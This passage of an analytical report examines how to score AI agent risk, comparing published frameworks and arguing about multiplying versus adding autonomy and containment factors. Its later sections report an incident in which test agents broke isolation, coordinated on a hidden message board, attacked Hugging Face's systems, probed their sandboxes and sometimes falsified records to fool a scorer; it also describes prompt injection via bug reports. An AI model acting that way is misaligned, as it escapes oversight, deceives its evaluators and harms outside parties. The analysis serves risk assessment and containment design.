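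AIVSS gives the same score whether a person reviews the work every 10 steps or every 500. Its autonomy grade depends on whether the agent can act without a person's approval, which it can in both cases. It scores the isolated machine lower than the developer's account, but both scores fall in the same severity band. A real assessor would probably give the flaw a lower CVSS score on the isolated machine, which would widen the gap.

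*Recursive Governance* is the only one of the three to separate all four settings, but it seems too lenient towards the developer's account. An agent that could delete the company's production database in seconds, as happened at PocketOS, would be in the middle tier, even with 500 steps between reviews. The tier also depends on one debatable grade. An assessor who decided that most of those 500 steps go unreviewed would raise the autonomy grade from 3 to 4, and the resulting score of 30.6 would put the agent in the riskiest tier.

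### How the frameworks compare

The evidence for these frameworks consists mostly of hypothetical examples. Several cite real incidents to explain why operators need a rating, but those incidents don't show that the ratings work. A better test would be to have assessors score many real deployments without knowing the outcomes, then check whether the ones that caused harm had received higher scores. The test should also measure how often two assessors agree, since changing a single grade can change the tier.

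| Framework | Inputs | Combining rule | Output | Role of containment | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Permitted actions, human oversight | Lookup | 4 scopes | Requirement | Illustrative examples |
| Huang | Read or write access, autonomy | Lookup and multiplication | 9 cells, scores from 1 to 9 | Mostly a requirement | Illustrative examples |
| Bilal and colleagues | Tools for reading and writing, gates | All conditions must hold | Rungs of autonomy | Part of each rung's definition | Literature review, with thin evidence on agents that make changes |
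| Nagaraj and Lee | Steps between checks, reversibility, reach | Tiering | Risk tier | Requirement | Simulation with illustrative inputs |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Criticality, autonomy, permission, impact | Multiplication | Score and 3 risk levels | Input and requirement | Hypothetical examples |
| OWASP | CVSS score, 10 characteristics, threat, mitigation | Uplift, then multiplication | 0 to 10, in 4 bands | Input, in several places | 10 hypothetical scenarios, with calibration planned |
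| Satta Chiris and Mishra | Risk dimensions, contexts, weights | Weighted average | 0 to 100 for each action | Mitigation after scoring | Real incidents cited as motivation |
| *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* | 12 dimensions, autonomy level | Worst grade | 3 tiers | Partly an input, then a requirement | 7 hypothetical profiles |
| *Recursive Governance* | Impact, autonomy, tools | Multiplication, then weighted addition | 0 to 38, in 3 tiers | No separate term | Simulation of 17 agents |

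## Whether the two factors multiply or add

Some published frameworks multiply their grades, while others add them, average them or take the worst one, so the same coding agent can land in one framework's lowest-risk tier and another's highest. The right rule depends on how an agent's actions and the barriers around it together determine the harm, and on what the grades measure.

### The case for multiplying

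The argument for multiplying the two factors has three premises. One is that harm occurs only when the agent takes a harmful action and containment fails to stop it. An agent that tries to delete a database it can't reach does no damage, and neither does an agent that has full access but never misuses it.

Multiplying also assumes that the two events are independent, so a harmful action doesn't make the barrier any more likely to fail. The chance of both is then the product of their separate chances. If one run in 10 includes a harmful action and the barrier fails in one run in 20, then one run in 200 ends in harm. In practice, a single attack can cause both the harmful action and the barrier's failure, which makes the product too low.

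The remaining premise is that both numbers are probabilities. The barrier failure probability *c* already is one. An autonomy level isn't, but an operator can turn the review horizon *T* into a probability by estimating the per-step hazard *h*. Each step is harmless with probability 1 − h, so all T steps are harmless with probability (1 − h)ᵀ. The chance of at least one harmful action is whatever remains:

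probability of harmful action = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

Nagaraj and Lee build this probability into an identity for expected harm:

expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × reach

One formula for an agent's risk follows the banking formula for expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the debt the bank would lose and by the amount owed. A 2% chance of default on a $100,000 loan, with 40% of the debt lost, gives an expected loss of $800. For an agent, severity is the size of the harm times the share of it that nobody can undo. That share depends on the chance that someone detects the harm in time and the chance that they can then repair it.

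In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a session has 12 consequential steps and a normal hazard of 0.004 per step, which gives a 4.7% chance of a harmful action. Suppose such an action damages 1,000 customer records that cost $50 each to rebuild, and 85% of the damage is recoverable. Severity is 15% of $50, or $7.50 per record, and expected harm is 0.047 × $7.50 × 1,000, or about $350 per session.

Containment can stop a harmful action, shrink its reach or make it reversible. Writing the chance of failing to stop it as a separate factor gives:

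expected harm = [1 − (1 − h)ᵀ] × c × severity × reach

Each barrier should enter this formula only once. If a network block keeps the agent away from 900 of the 1,000 records, the operator can lower the reach to 100 or lower *c*, but shouldn't do both.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that containment removes a fraction of the harm, unlike a bank's capital, which covers losses dollar for dollar. In their simulation, extra review capacity reduced the 99th-percentile loss by $4,056 per unit at first, but by only $589 per unit once there was already plenty. The simulation assumes that review has diminishing returns, so this result illustrates their argument more than it tests it. But the argument is sound for most barriers. A filter that catches 90% of harmful requests prevents far more harm when there are many such requests than when there are few.

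### How fast risk grows with the review horizon

Nagaraj and Lee state that doubling the horizon raises the probability of a harmful action "super-linearly at small h", meaning that it should more than double. But with a hazard of 0.004, their formula gives a probability of 4.7% at 12 steps and 9.2% at 24, which is slightly less than double. The probability is 87% at 500 steps and 98% at 1,000.

The probability grows almost in proportion to the horizon at first, then flattens as it approaches 100%, because the formula counts a run with harmful actions only once, however many it has. While T × h is small, an operator can use it to approximate the probability. This approximation is about 5% too high when T × h is 0.1, and 27% too high when it is 0.5. During an attack, the simulation raises the hazard for financial harm to 0.18. Twelve steps then give a 91% chance of a harmful action, and doubling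 the horizon adds only about 8 percentage points.

The *amount* of harm can still grow faster than the horizon. Suppose a harmful action keeps causing damage at every later step until a person checks, as when an agent builds on its own faulty code. A longer run has more harmful actions, and each has longer to do damage, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the expected damage. Nagaraj and Lee's remark would be right about this kind of harm, but the growth comes from severity, which they treat separately in their identity.

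### The coding agent in numbers

Suppose one in a thousand of the coding agent's consequential steps is harmful, so h is 0.001. Suppose also that strong containment fails to stop a harmful action with probability 0.01, and weak containment with probability 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for this agent.

The result also depends on how a barrier fails. Some barriers either work or fail for the whole run. For example, a network rule with a mistake in it lets every harmful request through until someone corrects it. The chance of harm is then the chance of a harmful action during the run times *c*. Other barriers can fail independently at each step, like an AI reviewer that judges every command separately and misses some. Each step then has a probability h × c of being both harmful and unstopped, and the chance of harm over the run is 1 − (1 − hc)ᵀ.

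| Review horizon | Containment | Chance of a harmful action | Chance of harm, barrier sound or unsound for the whole run | Chance of harm, barrier fails afresh at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | Strong (c = 0.01) | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 steps | Weak (c = 0.5) | 1.0% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 500 steps | Strong (c = 0.01) | 39.4% | 0.39% | 0.50% |
| 500 steps | Weak (c = 0.5) | 39.4% | 19.7% | 22.1% |

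If the barrier stays either sound or unsound for the whole run, strong containment divides the risk by 50 at either horizon. But it removes only about 0.5 percentage points of risk from the 10-step run, compared with about 19 from the 500-step run. So a company that can afford only one well-built sandbox should give it to the agent that runs for longer, if the two are otherwise alike. A score that added a point for weak containment would not reflect this difference, because it would add the same amount at every level of autonomy.

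How a barrier fails makes little difference over 10 steps but a large difference over very long runs. If the barrier is either sound for the whole run or unsound for the whole run, the chance of harm with strong containment is just under 1% after 5,000 steps, and it can never exceed 1% because a sound barrier stays sound. If the barrier instead has an independent chance of failing at each step, the chance of harm is 4.9% after 5,000 steps and continues to rise towards 100%.

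In both cases, an average of 0.05 harmful actions get through per 5,000-step run. With the faulty network rule, about one run in a hundred has no effective barrier, and around five harmful actions get through in that run. With the AI reviewer, harm occurs in about one run in twenty, usually from a single action. Expected harm alone doesn't capture this difference, even though a company might survive one leaked password more easily than five.

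### Comparing equal amounts of work

The table also makes the short horizon look safer than it is, because it compares 10 steps of work with 500. If the agent has 500 steps of work to do, reviewing it every 10 steps means 50 short runs. The chance that at least one of them includes a harmful action is again 39.4%, so checking more often doesn't by itself make harmful actions rarer.

A review reduces harm only if the reviewer rejects the action before it takes effect or cuts short the damage afterwards. A harmful action at a random point in a run is followed by an average of 4.5 steps in a 10-step run and 249.5 in a 500-step run. If damage accumulates at every later step, the longer runs cause about 55 times as much damage over the same amount of work. A review afterwards doesn't reduce harm that is complete in one step, as with the PocketOS deletion.

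An operator comparing two horizons should therefore compare them over the same amount of work, such as a week of bug fixes. The benefit of catching harm early belongs in the estimate of severity. Nagaraj and Lee analyze one bounded session at a time, which suits a customer service agent whose sessions end on their own but can mislead an operator deciding where to divide a long job.

### Harm that never meets the barrier

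The argument for adding the two factors starts with harm that containment isn't meant to stop. The coding agent on the isolated machine has to deliver its fix, so any security hole in the fix leaves the machine by a permitted route. The agents in AISI's July test likewise used internet access that AISI had allowed.

Total expected harm is then a sum:

total expected harm = c × (harm the barrier could stop) + harm through permitted routes

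Better containment lowers only the part of the expected harm that *c* multiplies. Suppose an escape during the 500-step run would cost the company $100,000, and there is also a 2% chance that the reviewer misses a serious hole in the finished fix, which would cost $50,000. The risk of a missed hole adds $1,000 of expected harm, however strong the containment is.

| Barrier failure probability | Expected harm from escapes | Expected harm from the fix | Total |
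|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $19,700 | $1,000 | $20,700 |
| 0.01 | $390 | $1,000 | $1,390 |
| 0.001 | $40 | $1,000 | $1,040 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Making the barrier 50 times better reduces the total by a factor of only 15. Making it another ten times better lowers the new total by a quarter, and even a perfect barrier leaves $1,000. To get below that, the company would have to review the fix more carefully or narrow the agent's task, for example by keeping the agent away from code that handles logins.

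Nagaraj and Lee also split financial harm into a recoverable part and an irreversible part, which they add. Review and rollback can shrink the recoverable part towards zero, but don't affect the irreversible part, which falls only if the operator makes the harmful action impossible. This is because they assume in their simplified model that review can't intercept an irreversible action. That assumption is reasonable for a deletion that takes nine seconds, but much less so for a wire transfer that can't go out until someone signs it. In their more detailed simulation, review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines.

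None of this justifies adding an autonomy grade to a containment grade. Harm through permitted routes also depends on autonomy, because a reviewer is more likely to miss a hole among 500 steps of changes than among 10. An operator should multiply the factors along each route to harm, then add the results for the different routes.

Expected losses can be added only if they are measured in the same unit, so a loss in leaked records can't be added directly to a loss in dollars. Adding the chances of harm gives only an approximation, which is accurate when the chances are small. If two independent routes have a 1% and a 2% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 2.98%, so the sum of 3% is close enough. If the chances are 40% and 50%, the sum is 90%, but the correct answer is 70%.

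### When adding is multiplying in disguise

Some established safety methods add scores for risk factors that multiply. This works because the scores are logarithms, or close to it, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For example, one can multiply 100 by 1,000 by adding two zeros to three zeros, which gives five zeros, or 100,000.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, is a well-known example. It puts each hazardous event into three classes:

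- **severity**, from no injuries (S0) to life-threatening or fatal ones (S3)
- **exposure**, or how often a car is in the situation where the fault would matter (E0 to E4)
- **controllability**, or how easily the driver could avoid the harm (C0 to C3)

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the rule as a sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 requires safety level D, the strictest. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 require levels C, B and A, and a lower total requires none. The lookup table in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives the same result as these sums in every cell.

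Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the example of a fault that could kill someone (S3), in a situation of medium probability (E3), where drivers can normally keep control (C2). The class numbers add up to 8, so the component needs level B. In the standard's guidance, E3 means 1% to 10% of operating time, and C2 means that at least 90% of drivers can usually avoid harm.

The sum works because neighbouring classes of exposure and controllability differ by "an order of magnitude". Electronic Design infers from the standard's examples that this means a factor of ten. If a situation becomes ten times rarer but drivers become ten times more likely to fail in it, the risk stays about the same, and so does the sum. Adding the severity class is harder to justify, because it treats each step, such as the one from severe to life-threatening injuries, as a factor of ten too, which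 is a value judgement and not a measurement.

The standard's treatment of zero shows that the underlying relationship is a product. A zero in any class overrides the sum, just as multiplying by zero gives zero. For example, an event with no injuries (S0), the highest exposure (E4) and the lowest controllability (C3) has a total of 7, which would normally require level A, but it gets no safety level.

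Multiplying the class numbers instead would give the same score to some combinations that the standard rates differently. Classes S1, E4 and C2 multiply to 8, and so do S2, E2 and C2. But their sums are 7 and 6, so the standard requires level A for the first combination and no level for the second.

Chemical engineers use a similar method, layer of protection analysis, to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, companies developed it in the 1990s as a simplified method based on order-of-magnitude estimates. Purdue University's training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* teaches the calculation in two ways.

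Suppose a plant's control system fails once every ten years, and the failure could seriously injure someone. An operator who responds to an alarm fails to prevent the accident one time in ten, and so does a pair of check valves. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one every 1,000 years. The course's target for a severe injury is one every 10,000 years, so the plant must cut the accident rate by another factor of ten.

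Engineers can do the same analysis by adding if they give each safeguard one "credit" for every tenfold reduction in risk. A table shows that this hazard needs three credits. The operator and the valves provide one each, so the plant is one credit short, which is the same tenfold shortfall as before.

This arithmetic has strict conditions. A safeguard earns credit only if it is independent of the original failure and of the other safeguards, and someone can audit it. Engineers can't count the same operator twice, or count training as a safeguard. An operator's response to an alarm earns credit only if there is enough time, which the course puts at about 20 minutes. In its example of a distillation column that could rupture from excess pressure, only the pressure relief valve earns credit, not the automatic interlock or the operator. Process Improvement Institute's *More Issues with LOPA From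 the Originators* warns that the simplified calculation is valid only if engineers follow the rules for what counts as a safeguard or an initial failure.

An operator could grade AI agents the same way. With a 10-step horizon, a hazard of 0.001 and a barrier failure probability of 0.01, the powers of ten are 1, −3 and −2. Their sum is −4, or one chance in 10,000, which matches the 0.01% in the earlier table. The method is less accurate when risk is high, because it leaves out the flattening. For 500 steps and weak containment, it gives 25%, compared with 19.7% from the full formula. That error is small next to the uncertainty in the hazard. The main difficulty is that published autonomy levels don't correspond to known multiples, which the method requires.

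### Why multiplying levels misleads

The numbers on an ordinal scale are only labels. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that people readily multiply these numbers, though nobody would try to multiply the words they stand for, such as "high risk" and "low severity".

Suppose one agent has an impact grade of 6 and an autonomy level of 4, while another has an impact grade of 9 and an autonomy level of 3. Multiplying gives scores of 24 and 27, so the second agent looks riskier. Renumbering the five autonomy levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, one of several schemes that Krisper lists, keeps them in the same order, but level 4 becomes 8 and level 3 becomes 4. The scores are then 48 and 36, so the first agent looks riskier even though neither agent has changed.

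Relabelling the autonomy levels also reverses the order of two sample agents in *Recursive Governance*, whose score includes the product of impact and autonomy. An agent that standardises market data scores 18.0, just below one that calculates exposure to trading partners, at 18.2. With the relabelled levels, they score 32.4 and 23.0. The original order therefore depends on an unstated assumption that the steps between autonomy levels are equal.

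Relabelling can still reverse the ranking if the grades are added. The first pair of agents has sums of 10 and 12 with the original labels, but 14 and 13 after relabelling. The ranking stays the same under every relabelling only when one agent is at least as high as the other on both scales and higher on one. For example, an agent with impact 9 and autonomy 4 is riskier than one with impact 6 and autonomy 3, provided that the grades are right and nothing else differs.

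### The record of risk matrices and priority numbers

Engineers and auditors have long used risk matrices, tables that combine a grade for frequency with a grade for severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

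Krisper repeats an example of Cox's that uses a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, while another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spill often enough to get the top frequency grade. The standard rates the small spills medium overall, because the severity of each is negligible, and rates the large spill high. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

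Cox also found that matrices can be worse than random guessing when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose a probability or loss above 50% counts as high, and a matrix rates a deployment as low-risk if neither is high. The table shows three deployments, with losses as a share of the company's annual budget.

| Chance of harm in a year | Loss if it happens | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
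|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | Low | 14% |
| 60% | 15% | Medium | 9% |
| 10% | 65% | Medium | 6.5% |

The deployment with the lowest rating has the highest expected loss. This is a particular concern for AI agents, because a sensible operator gives the most autonomy to the agents that can do the least harm. The automatic meeting reminders in Anthropic's usage data are an example, with high autonomy and low risk. A matrix of autonomy against impact may therefore work worst for the operators who have assigned autonomy most carefully.

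Another widely used score, the "risk priority number", multiplies three grades. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for finding weak points in a design, engineers grade each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then work on the one with the largest risk priority number (Wheeler, 2011).

A failure graded 10 for severity and 2 for both likelihood and detection scores 40 when the grades are multiplied. One graded 4 on all three scores 64, so it gets attention first, even though the other could be fatal. Krisper objects that easier detection can greatly lower the score without making the hazard any less severe. Detection does reduce risk if someone can act on it in time, but the formula lowers the score by the same amount whether or not anyone can.

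The car industry has since moved away from multiplying the three grades. Sensemore's *FMEA RPN Calculator* explains that engineers using a newer industry handbook look up the grades together in a table, so that "a high severity cannot be multiplied away". Carnegie Mellon University's *Risk Priority Number* (2014) offers a weighted sum as an alternative for weapon systems. The weights let engineers emphasise severity, but relabelling the ordinal grades can still change how the risks rank.

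Some defenders accept much of this criticism. *Definition and Analysis of a New Risk Priority Number Concept* calls the existing number "seriously flawed" but considers the method powerful, and proposes an equally easy-to-use replacement based on a sound model of risk. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that risk matrices prompt useful discussion, make priorities somewhat more consistent and direct attention to the highest risks. Talbot also objects that critics have studied matrices without the inputs and discussion that accompany them in real use.

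Talbot has a point that meetings about a score can be useful whatever the final score. A team that argues about whether its agent belongs at autonomy level 3 or 4 may discover that nobody knows who reads the logs. But this defence doesn't apply when a system automatically sets an agent's permissions from its score, because there is no discussion that could correct a bad ranking. Cox comes to the fairly moderate conclusion that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them.

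Krisper goes further and would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, which use ranges of real values and simulate the outcomes. For AI agents, the obstacle is estimating the per-step hazard. Nagaraj and Lee note that harmful actions are too rare to give good estimates, and that attackers work to make past estimates wrong. If the coding agent's operator knows only that the hazard lies between 0.0001 and 0.01, the chance of a harmful action in 500 steps is anywhere from 5% to 99%.

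Even so, the quantitative approach seems better for comparing settings. If a barrier is either sound or unsound for the whole run, halving *c* halves the risk, whatever the hazard. An operator can therefore tell which of two barriers is better without knowing the hazard, as long as it is the same in both settings. It may not be, because network access both weakens containment and raises the hazard by exposing the agent to attackers' instructions.

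The product formula can fail even with real numbers. Cox's *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) criticises a formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists. The formula ignores correlations between its three factors, and an intelligent attacker chooses targets after seeing the defences. An outsider trying to hijack an agent can do the same. A fixed probability of attack would then be misleading, because strengthening one barrier may only redirect the attacker to another.

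### Taking the worst grade

An operator who has only ordinal grades can avoid doing arithmetic on them by taking the worst one. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with two alternatives for driverless cars. The paper grades a car from 0 (best) to 3 (worst) on how well it can hand over to a backup system and how well other road users can predict its behaviour.

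Under the worst-grade rule, the weakest evidence determines the result. The additive rule starts with the backup grade and adds a penalty for poor predictability, 1 point for a grade of 2 and 2 points for a grade of 3, with the total capped at 3. The third option is a table in which experts assign a result to every combination.

The worst-grade rule isn't always stricter than the additive rule, although Shinde and colleagues describe it as conservative. A car with an excellent backup (0) and very poor predictability (3) gets a 3 under the worst-grade rule and a 2 under the additive rule. A car with a 2 on both gets a 2 under the worst-grade rule and a 3 under the additive rule. The worst-grade rule reflects a single severe weakness but doesn't account for how two moderate ones can combine.

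That makes it a poor fit for harm that requires both a harmful action and a failed barrier. An agent with a long review horizon and strong containment would get the same bad grade as one with a long horizon and weak containment, even though in the worked example their risks differ by a factor of 50. The rule suits conditions that are unacceptable on their own, such as giving an agent an unrestricted password to the production database. It also requires the two scales to match, so that a 3 for autonomy is about as serious as a 3 for containment.

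Shinde and colleagues use the additive rule only as an illustration, and think any standard rule would need calibration against data on real hazards. They also require that a worse grade on either factor never improve the result. An expert table for AI agents should meet the same requirement, and the experts should record the reason for each cell so that others can challenge it.

| How harm arises, or what the numbers are | Rule that fits | What it requires | Example |
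|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs both a harmful action and a failed barrier | Multiply the probabilities | Independent failures | Escape from the isolated machine |
| One event can cause both failures | Estimate the chance of both together | Evidence about shared causes | An attack that hijacks the agent and disables its monitor |
| Harm can occur by several separate routes | Add the expected harm from each route | A common unit of harm | An escape, and a security hole in the finished fix |
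| Each grade stands for a known multiple, such as ten | Add the grades | Equal multiples on every scale, and a separate rule for zero | Credits in layer of protection analysis |
| Ordinal grades, where one bad grade is unacceptable on its own | Take the worst grade | Scales that match each other | An unrestricted production password |
| Ordinal grades whose effects depend on each other | Look up each combination in a table | A written reason for each cell, and no improvement when a grade gets worse | Autonomy level against containment grade |

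## Why autonomy and containment failures occur together

The product formula assumes that harmful actions and containment failures are independent. For AI agents they often aren't, because the same conditions can push an agent into harmful actions and weaken the barriers around it. Safety engineers use the term "common cause" for a single event that makes several safeguards fail together, such as a power cut that disables a building's alarm and its electric locks.

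Suppose attackers target 3% of the coding agent's runs by hiding instructions in bug reports. In an ordinary run, there is a 1% chance of a harmful action and a 1% chance that the barrier would fail to stop it. Under attack, the chances are 90% and 50%.

| | Ordinary run | Run under attack | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 97% | 3% | 100% |
| Chance of a harmful action | 1% | 90% | 3.7% |
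| Chance that the barrier fails | 1% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Chance of harm | 0.01% | 45% | 1.4% |

Multiplying the two averages, 3.7% and 2.5%, gives a 0.09% chance of harm per run. The true figure is 1.4%, about 15 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the few runs under attack.

The product formula still works if the operator measures *c*, the barrier failure probability, in the runs where a harmful action occurs. In this example, that probability is 37%. An operator who tests the barrier only in ordinary runs will measure 1%.

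### One attack, several failures

In banking, "wrong-way risk" is the tendency of a bank's exposure to a trading partner to grow just as the partner becomes less able to pay. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have a more severe form of this risk, because one attack can make an agent take harmful actions, suppress the logs that would reveal them, and activate old permissions that widen the agent's reach.

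The simulation covered 500,000 episodes of 12 steps each, and an adversary triggered 3% of them. In a triggered episode, the hazard rose, the recoverable share of the damage fell from 85% to 25%, and the agent's reach grew by a factor of 2.5.

Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per episode, while accounting for how the factors vary together gave $1,775. The error was worse in the tail, where triggered episodes, only 3% of the total, made up 98% of the worst 1%. An operator who studied only typical sessions would therefore learn almost nothing about those with the largest losses.

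The parameters are illustrative, so the true loss for a real agent need not be about twice the naive estimate. The ratio depends on how strongly an attack changes each factor, which is why it was 15 in the coding agent example. But when the factors rise together, multiplying their averages always gives too low a figure.

Nagaraj and Lee also stress-tested, in different ways, a set of safeguards that had kept losses within its limits. A moderate push on every factor at once broke all the limits, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3, but no single change broke them all. A test team that attacks one barrier at a time could therefore pass a deployment that a broad attack would defeat with fairly little effort.

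### The isolation that failed in July 2026

Autonomy and containment can also fail together without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each agent ran in its own container with no direct connection to the internet, and separate controls governed its network access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents fully from one another.

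An auditor who had confirmed these settings might well have given the host and network a grade of 2 on the 0-to-3 scale used earlier for the coding agent, but the isolation of both failed. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 parts of its production system and downloaded four private code repositories.

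The 700 failures of isolation were connected, because the agents all relied on one internal service and a weakness that one agent found was available to the rest. More than 50 agents joined the unsanctioned message board within a few hours of its first message. The effects also outlasted the original runs. On July 19, traces of the earlier intrusion made it easier for a different model to regain access that OpenAI had already cut off.

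Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work to make their solutions look legitimate to an automated scorer. METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small-scale. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read, and saw little sign that the agents were trying to fool people. Even so, a monitor that depends on an agent's own account will be least reliable when the agent has misbehaviour to conceal.

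Prevention and detection both failed during the same tests. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. OpenAI had been unaware of the breach for about a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### More time to find a gap

OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. It measured the length of work in reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates as it thinks.

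Task difficulty mattered too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The effects of run length and difficulty are hard to separate, because agents tend to keep working on impossible tasks. But OpenAI gave the agents a range of token budgets, so the relation with length probably isn't just a side effect of difficulty.

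OpenAI's result undermines the assumption that step 400 is as safe as step 4. It doesn't show how much *c* rises with each extra step, and a token budget is not the same as a review horizon. Probing a sandbox is itself a harmful action and gives the agent another chance to find a gap, so this one behaviour can raise both the per-step hazard and the probability that the barrier fails.

Suppose that at each step, the coding agent has a 1 in 50,000 chance of coming across a gap in its isolation, and the gap stays open for the rest of the run. At each later step, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking an action that causes harm. The table compares three ways of dividing 500 steps of work, assuming the company gives the agent a fresh machine after every check.

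| How the company divides the work | Chance of harm over all 500 steps |
|---|---|
| 50 runs of 10 steps | 0.0045% |
| 5 runs of 100 steps | 0.048% |
| 1 run of 500 steps | 0.21% |

The single long run is about 47 times as risky as the 50 short ones, for the same amount of work. With a fixed barrier, shorter runs helped only by letting a reviewer catch harm earlier. Here they also reduce the chance of harm, because the agent can no longer use any gap it has found once the company replaces the machine.

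Starting each run on a fresh machine helps much less if the run can pick up earlier runs' discoveries from shared storage. OpenAI's agents passed on discoveries through the message board, which made many separate runs behave more like one very long one.

With the same numbers, the agent has a 0.02% chance of finding a gap in a 10-step run and a 1% chance in a 500-step run. A company that tested only 10-step runs would underestimate the risk of a 500-step run by a factor of 50.

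### When a better model is riskier

A new model may make fewer mistakes than the old one and still be more dangerous in the same sandbox. Suppose the old model has a hazard of 0.001 per step, and the barrier fails to stop 1% of its harmful actions. The new model has half the hazard but is better at finding gaps in the barrier, which fails to stop 5% of its harmful actions.

| Model | Review horizon | Chance of a harmful action | Barrier failure probability | Chance of harm |
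|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 500 steps | 39.4% | 1% | 0.39% |
| New | 500 steps | 22.1% | 5% | 1.1% |
| New | 2,000 steps | 63.2% | 5% | 3.2% |

The company would see fewer mistakes at 500 steps, even though the chance of harm had nearly tripled. If the better record then encouraged the company to let the agent run four times as long, the risk would rise to eight times the original, as the last row shows. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the longer run doesn't weaken the barrier any further.

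The OpenAI incident suggests that size and benchmark scores are poor guides to this kind of capability. The internal research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration among agents, and it drove most of the intrusion. This wasn't a controlled comparison of the two models, but OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing increased during part of one of the research model's training runs. The training rewarded some of that probing because it helped agents complete their tasks.

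Persistence also makes a long review horizon attractive. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle isn't worth leaving alone for 500 steps. The agents that operators most want to run unattended may therefore be the most likely to keep testing any barrier that blocks them.

### Reviewers under load

The autonomy rating includes human review, but the quality of that review depends partly on containment. A weakly contained agent has to ask permission more often, and a person facing hundreds of requests will read each one less carefully, as Claude Code's users did. The effective review horizon then grows, although the official one stays the same.

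Those users' 93% approval rate doesn't show how many mistakes they made, because it doesn't show which requests a careful person would have refused. An operator could test for mistakes by adding a few clearly unacceptable but harmless requests to the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reviewers making such errors in related work. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments (simulated tasks on which its models practise) faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person had to judge each one. Reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate or blame fatigue, so this is evidence that reviewers under a heavy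 load miss things, but it doesn't show how often.

OpenAI's staff mishandled a correct warning. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, nearly two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. Responders correctly traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and identified the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage on July 4, the company found a serious compromise, took the affected service offline and applied fixes. It resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

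In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a reviewer checks the most suspicious actions first but can check only a limited number. When an attack raises many flags at once, a smaller share of them gets reviewed. Nagaraj and Lee assume a 90% success rate for the actions that are reviewed, but a tired reviewer might do worse.

Suppose a reviewer can properly examine 20 requests a day, catches 90% of the harmful ones among those, and approves everything else. If harmful requests are scattered randomly through the queue, the reviewer catches 90% of them when there are 20 requests a day but only 9% when there are 200. If a sandbox cut the 200 requests by 84%, as Claude Code's did, 32 would remain, and the reviewer would catch 56% of the harmful ones. Better containment would make the same reviewer about six times as effective.

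### Many agents on one model

Agents built on the same model share its weaknesses, so a bad update or a successful attack can affect all of them at once. A company that runs hundreds of these agents therefore can't assume that only a few will fail at a time, as it could if their failures were independent.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated the difference for recoverable financial losses by calculating how much money per agent would cover losses in 99% of cases. The amount was $2,245 for a single agent and $153 each for a group of 256 independent agents. When all 256 shared one model, it was $782 each, about five times as much as for independent agents. For the whole group, that is roughly $200,000 instead of $39,000. These inputs are illustrative too, but the pattern is familiar from banking, where a recession hits many borrowers together however many loans a bank makes.

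Rating deployments one at a time won't reveal the risk that losses will cluster across agents. When Nagaraj and Lee increased the correlation between agents from 0.55 to 0.80, no single-episode limit was exceeded, because correlation changes how losses cluster across agents, not the size of each agent's losses. A company could give each of its bug-fixing agents a satisfactory rating and still face an unacceptable loss from all of them together.

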